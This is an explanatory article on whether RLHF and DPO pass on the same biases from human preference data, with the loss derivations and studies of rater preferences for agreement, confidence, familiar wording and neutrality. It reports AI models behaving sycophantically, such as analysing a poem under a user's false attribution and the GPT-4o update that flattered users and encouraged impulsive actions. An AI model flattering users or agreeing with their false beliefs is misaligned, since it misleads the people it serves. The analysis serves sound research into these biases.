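# Whether DPO and RLHF inherit the same distortions from the same human preference data

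## How DPO and RLHF learn from human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both tune a language model on human judgements of its answers. In both methods, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the chosen ones. Developers apply these methods late in training to turn a model that can continue any text into an assistant that answers in ways people like. People don't always prefer true or useful answers. For example, raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, and the model can learn this bias from their ratings. RLHF and DPO process the ratings differently, so they may not pass on the same biases, or may pass them on to different degrees.

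DPO and RLHF both use preference data, which consist of prompts, each with two answers and a label for the one the rater chose. Training changes the policy, which is the language model treated as a probability distribution over answers. The policy's probability of giving answer y to prompt x is written π(y | x).

### One pair of answers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked AI assistants to analyse famous poems that the prompts credited to the wrong poet. In one prompt, they attributed John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath. The assistant could name Donne when asked directly who wrote the poem, but it analysed the poem as Plath's when the user made that mistake.

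We can build a preference pair from that exchange. Answer A discusses the poem fluently and at length as Plath's, while answer B begins by pointing out that Donne wrote it. A is sycophantic, meaning that it puts agreement with the user's stated or implied belief ahead of truth or sound judgement. Many raters will choose B, but others will miss the error or enjoy A more. Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer truthful answers to well-written sycophantic ones, but not reliably. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of raters choose A.

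### RLHF: a model of the ratings, then optimisation against it

The classic RLHF recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate example answers written by about 40 contractors. Later training starts from the resulting model. A fixed copy of that model also serves as the reference policy, and the model being trained is penalized for departing from it.

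OpenAI's contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, so a single ranking yielded up to 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels contain a fair amount of disagreement. OpenAI then fitted a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model is a second network, built by replacing the last layer of the SFT model. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y).

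To get from choices to numbers, the method needs an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of choosing one answer over another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. With y_w for the chosen answer, y_l for the rejected one and D for the preference data, the loss that training minimises is

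$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma(d_\phi)\big], \qquad d_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

Here d_φ is how far the chosen answer's reward exceeds the rejected one's, and the loss falls as it grows. If every rater chose A, widening the gap would always lower the loss. If 60% chose A, the loss is lowest when the reward for A, the answer about Plath, is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes nothing, because the loss depends only on the gaps between them. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true or why raters chose it, so the gap of 0.41 reflects only how often they chose A.

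In the last stage the reward model takes the raters' place. The policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm is usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small, cautious steps. Its target is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_\pi,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

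The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers over a set of prompts D_π. The second is the penalty, in which the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the reference policy, and β sets the penalty's weight. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, while a small one gives the optimiser "more freedom to chase reward", as Lambert puts it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Without the penalty, the policy could produce answers unlike any in the preference data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or end up repeating a few high-scoring answers.

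This stage uses no human labels directly. InstructGPT's PPO run used about 31,000 prompts without ratings. A and B need not appear again. The policy may instead be answering someone who has made an arithmetic mistake, and its training then depends on whether the reward model, having fitted many pairs like the one about Donne, gives a higher score to answers that go along with the mistake. Developers can also repeat the cycle by sending the new policy's answers back to raters. OpenAI did some of this, though most of its comparisons used answers from SFT models.

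### DPO: the same pairs, without the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the middle step. DPO trains the policy on the pairs themselves, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

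This is the reward-model loss with the reward replaced by an implicit reward, β log ρ. Here ρ is the probability that the current policy gives an answer, divided by the probability that the reference policy gives it. Its logarithm is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The loss is therefore low when training has increased the chosen answer's probability by a larger factor than the rejected answer's.

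Before training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss for each pair is log 2, about 0.69. If a rater chose A over B, each update raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B. The update is weighted by σ(implicit reward of B − implicit reward of A), so it is larger the more the implicit rewards wrongly favour B. The weight is one half at the start, approaches 1 if the policy moves towards B, and shrinks as A's implicit reward rises above B's. For example, if β is 0.1 and the log-ratio after some training is +2 for A and −3 for B, the gap in implicit reward is 0.5, the loss is about 0.47 and the weight is about 0.38. A rating that favours B has the opposite effect, and training balances these opposing updates across the whole dataset. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a simpler version without the weight could make the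 model degenerate.

Ideally, the answers in the preference pairs come from the SFT model that also serves as DPO's reference policy. Many developers, however, reuse public preference data whose answers came from another model. If they have no access to that model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training a reference policy to imitate the chosen answers. This matters for bias because a model trained this way has already learned some of what raters like before DPO itself begins.

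### What the two methods share and where they differ

DPO and RLHF can use the same pairs, labels, starting model and reference policy. Both assume that raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the RLHF objective, so under ideal conditions the two methods have the same best policy, but they train toward it differently.

| | RLHF | DPO |
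|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A separate network that can score any answer | None; the policy's own probabilities imply a reward |
| Answers used to train the policy | Fresh ones, which the policy generates during training | The two fixed answers in each pair |
| Prompts used to train the policy | Those in the preference data, or others without ratings | Those in the preference data |
| Penalty for leaving the reference policy | A separate term, computed on fresh answers | Part of the loss, through the ratios |

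These differences make the phrase "trained on the same data" ambiguous. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, use it strictly, to mean that the DPO model and the reward model train on the same dataset and PPO takes its prompts from it too. Even then, the PPO policy trains on answers it has just produced, which are not in any dataset. The two methods also differ in how the Donne pair affects the reply to the user with the arithmetic slip. Under RLHF, the effect depends first on how the reward model generalises, and then on which answers the policy happens to produce in training. Under DPO, it depends only on how the policy itself generalises from the two fixed answers.

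According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), developers of leading models increasingly train many specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning and merge them into one, while the open Olmo 3 recipe runs SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In *Lecture 6* of a course on these methods, Lambert calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model" and notes that in most modern DPO a strong language model, not a person, supplies the labels.

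### Distortion, and three claims about it

A distortion is a systematic preference in the ratings for some feature of answers other than the quality the developers wanted to measure. It can arise even when raters make no mistakes. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI had its contractors prioritise helpfulness when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about".

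Agreeing with a user is not in itself a distortion. If a user credits "Song" to Donne, the user is right and a good answer agrees. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the chosen answers in three preference datasets were somewhat more validating on average, but that the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) count agreement only on prompts that convey a false belief.

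Raters' preference for a feature can be compared with the change in a model's tendency to produce it if both are measured in log-odds. The label tilt is the log-odds that raters choose the answer with the feature when the other answer lacks it. If they choose it 60% of the time, the label tilt is 0.41. The corresponding measure for the model is the log-odds that the trained policy produces an answer with the feature, minus the same log-odds for the reference policy.

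A training method *inherits* a bias from the labels if it moves the model in the direction of that bias and would not have done so with unbiased labels. For example, if raters favor agreement and a model goes from agreeing with 50% of mistaken users before training to 60% after, its log-odds of agreeing have risen from 0 to 0.41, in the direction of the raters' bias.

Training enlarges the bias if it shifts the model's log-odds by more than the bias in the ratings. If the same policy had ended up agreeing with 90% of mistaken users, its log-odds of agreeing would have risen by about 2.2, more than five times the bias in the ratings, even though no rater's opinion had changed.

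A training method *creates* a bias if the model learns a preference that is absent from the labels or opposite to the one they contain. Both RLHF and DPO can do this. In RLHF, the reward model can overrate a kind of answer that no rater compared, and PPO can then steer the policy towards it. In DPO, the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, so, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the pair doesn't specify which.

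Writers often claim inheritance and enlargement together, but evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), for instance, starts from the premise that reward models can absorb annotators' bias and that policy optimisation can then amplify it. The terminology also varies. Shapira and colleagues use "amplification" to mean any rise in sycophancy above the model's level before preference training, which covers both the move to 60% and the move to 90%.

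The same paper states that optimisation pressure "can amplify but does not create these biases". This is right for the step the paper analyses there, in which the reward is fixed and the optimum is exact. Training then only reweights the reference policy's answers by their reward, so any new bias must already be in the reward. But RLHF also fits that reward to a limited set of pairs, which can introduce a bias that isn't in the labels. The reference policy may also have been sycophantic from the start, because of its pretraining or the SFT demonstrations. A high rate of agreement after training is therefore weak evidence for any of the three claims unless someone has also measured the same model's agreement beforehand and the bias in the labels.

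## What raters reward: agreement, confidence and uncontroversial answers

Raters who choose confident, agreeable or neutral answers may well be choosing the better ones. People who know a subject usually write about it confidently, a user who is right should get agreement, and a fair answer to a disputed question often doesn't take a side. To show a distortion, researchers therefore need to compare equally good answers that differ in the feature being studied, or use a statistical model that adjusts for quality. They have come closest to this for agreement and familiar wording. The evidence on confidence is narrower, and the evidence that raters favour politically neutral answers is thin.

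### Agreement with the user

The main early study of whether raters reward agreement for its own sake dates from 2023. Sharma and colleagues drew 15,000 comparisons at random from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public set of preference data from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. For each pair, GPT-4 answered 24 questions about which answer was, for example, more truthful, more empathetic or more concise. Two of the questions asked which answer agreed better with the beliefs the user had stated, and with those the user had only implied. GPT-4 could also call a pair level. The researchers coded each verdict as +1, −1 or 0 and fitted a logistic regression that predicts the rater's choice:

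$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here φ_i is the verdict on feature i and α_i is the weight that raters appear to give it. This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, except that the reward gap is a weighted sum of named features instead of the output of a neural network.

The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in a held-out set of 1,000 pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (about 72%). With all other features equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. A move from 50% to 56% is a label tilt of 0.24, smaller than the 0.41 in the invented Donne example. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, so a sycophantic answer gains from one preference and loses from the other.

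Agreement always stayed near the top when the researchers left out a sixth of the data at a time, removed individual features from the regression, or had Claude 2 do the labelling, though authoritativeness ranked higher in some of these runs. The two questions about agreement overlapped too much to separate their effects, so the paper reports only the combined effect.

A harder problem is that the regression pools users who were right with users who were wrong. When the user is right, the answer that agrees with them is also the true one, so the regression relies on GPT-4's judgments of truthfulness to separate the effect of agreement from the effect of being correct. If GPT-4 missed some errors, part of the reward for being correct would be attributed to agreement.

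Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where the user was always wrong. They sorted 266 misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty. For each one, five crowd-workers chose between an answer that corrected the user with an explanation and an answer that agreed. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, since the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 samples. The crowd-workers usually preferred the correction, but this preference weakened as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so the test mostly measured whether they could spot a well-argued falsehood. It gives little evidence about whether people enjoy hearing that they are right, which would need a different fix. Fact-checking tools would help raters who are fooled but might do little for raters who like the flattery.

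Later work suggests the tilt is less universal. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people compared ordinary answers with versions altered to show a particular bias. They chose the sycophantic version about 50% of the time, showing no tilt. Language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time, a tilt of between 1.1 and 1.7. The difference between the human result and hh-rlhf may arise because people easily notice flattery added to an answer, and some dislike it, whereas they can mistake agreement on substance for competence. Language models now supply many of the labels used for DPO, so a strong tilt towards agreement in those labels may come from the judging model.

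Chatbot users judge answers to their own questions, which crowd-workers usually don't. The best evidence of what these users reward comes from an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI rolled out on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The update unintentionally made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

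OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI noted that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and it believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Before the launch, a small group of users had tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, and the company launched the update based on the users' response.

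The episode supports the claim that users can reward sycophancy in the short run, but it doesn't show how strongly. OpenAI published no counts of ratings, and it had changed how the model used memory and fresh data at the same time. A thumbs-up also rates a single answer, so it isn't pairwise preference data. The primary reward signal may be the more useful detail. If it did restrain sycophancy, one source of feedback can discourage what another encourages, and human feedback has no single bias that every model trained on it will inherit.

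### Confident wording

A confidently worded answer can still be wrong or poorly calibrated, meaning that it doesn't express doubt where an error is likely. Raters distort the preference data if they reward the confident tone itself. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether they do in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models.

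They first asked what an overall score captures. One group of crowd-workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group marked whether it contained any of ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less. The crowd-workers also had trouble judging facts separately from their general impression. When the researchers showed them a text written for a different prompt, they marked it as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

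In the second experiment, the model received a hidden instruction to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Crowd-workers again marked errors, and the authors checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates. The crowd-workers missed some factual errors, and they missed more in assertive texts than in cautious ones. They also reported more errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without any instruction about tone, although by the authors' count the cautious texts contained fewer factual errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

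The researchers controlled the tone, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a regression on existing ratings. But they did the expert checking themselves, knowing what they hoped to find, and they say their labels are not strictly unbiased. The cautious instruction also told the model to write as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, which is a poor imitation of how an informed person expresses doubt. This instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the researchers had to exclude refusals from the comparison of errors.

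The evidence is less clear on whether tone affects raters' choices as well as their detection of errors. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a text seemed and its overall score, with different people giving the two ratings, but they point out that good answers may simply seem more assertive. In the regression on hh-rlhf, authoritativeness sometimes predicted pairwise choices better than any other feature, which adds some support for an effect of tone. The instructions given to GPT-4 there described authoritative answers as ones that "may not adequately express nuance", which is close to the kind of confidence that would count as a distortion.

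More recently, however, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people tended to prefer answers that embraced flexibility or uncertainty, while all three language models it studied tended to prefer answers about concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes. This counts against the broader claim that people dislike doubt. It doesn't contradict the finding about missed errors, because being open-ended about a personal decision is different from admitting that a date might be wrong. The evidence that raters favour confident falsehoods is therefore stronger than the evidence that they dislike appropriate hedging.

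### Familiar wording

An answer can be uncontroversial because it uses familiar wording, takes a neutral stance or offers a compromise between people who disagree. Raters could favour any one of these without favouring the others, and researchers have done little to measure any of these preferences except the one for familiar wording.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the taste for it typicality bias. They start from findings in psychology that people like what they have met before and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. To measure familiarity, they use the probability that a base model, meaning a model trained only to continue text, gives to an answer. They then assume that raters' reward has the form

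$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and π_ref is the base model. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two answers to the same prompt. If α is above zero, raters favour the more typical of two equally useful answers.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating and tested whether typicality predicted which answer raters had found more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. At those values, raters find an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival more helpful about 59% of the time. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, α was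 0.46 to 0.49.

They then checked four more datasets with five smaller base models. In every case, the preferred answer was also the more typical one more than half the time, but this count doesn't adjust for correctness because most of these datasets had no separate correctness ratings. The preference for typical answers was weakest in OpenAI's TL;DR, in which people compared summaries. It was about as strong in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels, as in the other datasets, so it isn't confined to human raters.

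The results can be put on the same scale as those for agreement:

| Answer with the feature | Ratings | How often it wins | Label tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees better with the user, other features level | hh-rlhf, Sharma and colleagues | Up to about 56% | Up to 0.24 |
| Altered to be sycophantic | Human choices in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* | About 50% | About 0 |
| More typical by one standard deviation, equally correct | HelpSteer, Zhang and colleagues | 59–60% | 0.35–0.39 |
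| More typical by any amount | TL;DR, Zhang and colleagues | 52–56% | 0.06–0.26 |
| More typical by any amount | UltraFeedback (GPT-4 labels), Zhang and colleagues | 58–60% | 0.30–0.41 |

The rows adjust for different things, so they are only roughly comparable. The preference for typical text seems at least as strong as the preference for agreement, and all of these preferences are modest. The experiments on confidence don't provide a comparable figure because their raters scored each text instead of choosing between two.

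Part of the typicality effect may be legitimate, because two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model tends to give garbled or rambling text a low probability. Typical text can be controversial, since many heated opinions are predictable. The finding best supports the conclusion that raters prefer conventional writing, such as a familiar joke about coffee.

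If raters teach a model to write conventionally, and that model then labels the next dataset, the preference for conventional writing could grow with each generation of training. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this in two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had the model from each stage of training write short stories and then judge pairs of stories. The writing became more predictable after SFT and DPO, but the preference for predictable stories hardly changed. Their best estimates put any increase over the base model at less than one percentage point for every trained model, though with only ten story prompts they couldn't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. Training did make the judgments depend more on a story's length and on the order in which the two stories appeared.

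### Neutral answers and raters who disagree

Fairness on a political question means describing the positions accurately and giving weight to the evidence. Raters' preference for neutrality becomes a distortion when they favor an answer that treats a settled fact as open or withholds a conclusion the evidence supports. To test for this, a study would need to have raters choose between a neutral and a committed answer to the same question, both equally accurate, which none of the studies above did.

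The existing evidence is about refusals, the most extreme way to avoid controversy, and it suggests that people don't much like them. Refusals lowered scores more than any other error in the ratings that Hosking and colleagues collected, although those tasks were not political. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, was about four percentage points less favourable than people to answers that fulfilled a sensitive request directly. Similarly, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that language models favoured vague answers more than people did. Raters may still like polite, balanced answers, which aren't refusals and needn't be vague. But the raters' own taste is not the obvious explanation when a chatbot avoids commitment.

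Pooled ratings can favour a neutral answer even when every rater prefers a partisan one. Suppose a question has a left-wing, a right-wing and a neutral answer, and half the raters lean each way. Each rater's reward is 1 for an answer from their own side, 0 for the neutral answer and −3 for one from the other side. Under the Bradley–Terry model, left-leaning raters choose the neutral answer over the left-wing one 27% of the time, and right-leaning raters do so 95% of the time. By symmetry, the pooled raters choose the neutral answer over either partisan answer 61% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.45.

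The effect in this example depends on people disliking the other side's answer more than they like their own. If the reward for the other side's answer were −1, the pooled choice would be even. A compromise suits a developer who wants an answer most people can accept, but it is a distortion if the developer wants accuracy on a question where one side is right.

Developers can also remove disagreement before training. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes that HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer, leaves out samples on which raters disagreed strongly. It attributes disagreement in such samples to causes including ambiguous prompts, different tastes in length and format, and refusals. Some raters also overlooked errors or thought them less serious than others did. Filtering therefore removes careless labels along with comparisons that would show minority tastes. This could push a dataset towards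 answers that offend nobody, a plausible inference that no direct measurement yet supports.

Whether a rater's choice counts as an error also depends on the instructions they received. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to rank answers based "solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". If one of them preferred an answer that fitted their politics, the label recorded what the researchers had asked for, whereas the same choice by a contractor told to judge accuracy would be an error.

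### What people say they value and what they reward

Raters often say that correctness matters to them. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), about half of the written reasons for a choice contained a word linked to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing". These statements may conflict with the low weight that crowd-workers gave factual errors in their scores.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what people say they value in AI answers with what they reward, using a public dataset called PRISM. In late 2023, PRISM participants rated how important various qualities of AI answers were to them. They then held several conversations in which up to four models answered their opening message, and they scored each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models. Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of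 each answer, seven meant to match qualities in the survey and five that the survey had not mentioned.

Features that people did not mention as priorities, such as length, formatting and refusal language, predicted scores at least as well as the features designed to match their stated priorities. People who said a quality mattered to them did not give higher scores to answers with more of the matching text feature, but they did favour answers from models that *other* participants perceived as strong on that quality.

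This suggests that people do reward the qualities they name, as they perceive them. Readers usually can't observe whether an answer is factual, so they infer it from cues in the text, and the work on assertiveness shows how one such cue can mislead. A simpler explanation is that the text measures were poor, since counting words from a list is a crude way to measure how informative an answer is. Chen and colleagues treat this kind of mismatch as one of several possible causes. A model trained on the ratings has the same difficulty, because it too can only infer what people were rewarding from the text.

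The priorities participants reported also changed with the situation. In the survey, they rated the importance of factuality at 88.7 out of 100 on average, and fit with their own values at only 54.2. When they later explained why they had chosen a particular answer, factuality averaged 79.4 and values 67.0. Most of the conversations were about values or controversial topics, which probably explains some of the shift. Even so, questionnaire answers may be an unreliable guide to raters' priorities, especially to how much they reward agreement with their own views.

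Information about a particular person raised the accuracy of predicting that person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices together raised it by 1.11. People's preferences did differ in stable ways, particularly over length, but about six conversations per person were too few to estimate those differences well.

### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

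A rater has to choose even when neither answer seems better. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings on value-laden questions don't express a preference the rater held before being asked. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, in which people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question a few months apart. Some ratings express no opinion, and others express a view the rater formed on the spot from whatever stood out, such as the wording or the order of the options. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people can have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

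If inconsistent ratings were random, they would weaken a tilt. Suppose raters with real preferences choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time, and a fifth of all labels are coin flips. The overall share of agreeable choices falls to 58%, and the tilt falls from 0.41 to 0.32 in log-odds. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The effect may not be the same size in ordinary preference data, because these raters judged harm instead of choosing between two helpful answers, and because inconsistent raters may also differ from the rest in their values.

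Consistent labels are not necessarily good labels. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The second rater could reward validation every time and pass any consistency test, yet steadily bias the labels towards agreement when the developer wanted accuracy.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes the strain of rating work as another source of shared error. If distressing material or long shifts changed what raters found appealing, and many raters worked under the same conditions, collecting more labels would not average the change away. The paper proposes a way to test this but has no results yet. Most public evidence about strain in this kind of work comes from content moderation, and little of it concerns people who compare chatbot answers.

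## The argument that both methods learn the same bias

The case for expecting the same bias from RLHF and DPO has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The labels are tilted. When one answer has a certain feature and the other lacks it, raters choose the answer with the feature more often than its quality justifies.
2. Both methods fit these labels with the same Bradley–Terry likelihood, which treats every choice as evidence of quality.
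3. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, both methods have the same optimal policy.
4. So both methods shift the model's behaviour by the same amount.

The first premise is a claim about people, and the evidence supports it for some features and datasets. The second follows from the two loss functions. The third is a theorem, and the argument depends mostly on it. Some papers assume it. For instance, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives a single optimal policy for "RLHF (or DPO)" and argues that models trained by either method fail to represent diverse preferences.

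### From tilted labels to a tilted reward

A tilt affects training only through mixed pairs, in which one answer has the feature and the other lacks it. As Shapira and colleagues point out, a pair of agreeing answers gives no information about how agreement compares with correction. For each prompt, they average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer across all possible mixed pairs. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing answers exactly when this average is above zero.

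The average log-odds can favor one kind of answer even when raters choose the other kind more often. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally clear. They then choose the agreeing answer in 54% of all mixed pairs, but the lopsided result against the tenth correction pulls the average log-odds down to about −0.09, so the learned reward is on average slightly higher for corrections.

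The Bradley–Terry likelihood is the probability that a set of rewards assigns to the choices raters made. Fitting it means assuming that each comparison is a "noisy but unbiased measurement of the quality gap", as *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) puts it. If raters favour a feature for reasons other than quality, the fitted reward will favour it too. No one can tell from the choices alone whether raters share a bias towards a feature or the feature makes answers better.

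Biases that most raters share survive this fitting better than personal ones, which largely average out. In Ferrara and colleagues' model, each rater adds a private bonus to the reward of any answer with the feature. The bonus is the average over all raters plus that rater's deviation from it. A policy can represent the average, which depends only on the prompt and the answer, but not the deviation, because the rater's identity is not an input to the policy. The same holds for a standard reward model, whose only inputs are the prompt and the answer.

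Ferrara and colleagues tested this for DPO with a bias they had planted. They took answers from the UltraFeedback dataset and signed each one with a first name that signalled a gender and an ethnicity. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on the pairs, with an average bias of about 1.0 in log-odds towards each favoured attribute. The model initially signed with either kind of name equally often, but after DPO it gave the favoured kind a probability of 0.96. Because the researchers assigned the signatures and the biases, the quality of the answers can't explain the shift. Extending the conclusion to RLHF requires the argument's third premise.

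### Deriving the DPO loss from the RLHF objective

The proof that both methods have the same best policy begins with the last stage of RLHF. Take one prompt x and hold the reward r fixed. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own answers, so it can go inside the same average as the reward, and the quantity to maximise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

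Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution over answers, which multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

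Z(x) is the normalising constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Written in terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)-\log Z(x)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the policy. The first is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum. RLHF's ideal result is therefore the reference policy with every answer reweighted by its reward, and a smaller β makes the reweighting stronger. Developers can't calculate π* directly because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could give, so they use PPO to approach π*.

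Rafailov and colleagues then run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is still impractical to compute, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

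$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

Substituting this difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of π*, gives exactly the DPO loss. To complete the proof, Rafailov and colleagues show that every reward has a matching policy, so DPO does not search a smaller set. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward gives the implicit reward of a valid policy. This changes neither the preferences the reward predicts nor its optimal policy, because the subtracted amount is the same for every answer to the prompt.

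Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that the DPO loss and the reward-model loss have the same lowest possible value. They also prove that any policy exact RLHF would produce minimises the DPO loss. However, when the preference data leave some answers uncompared, a policy can minimise the DPO loss without being one that exact RLHF would produce.

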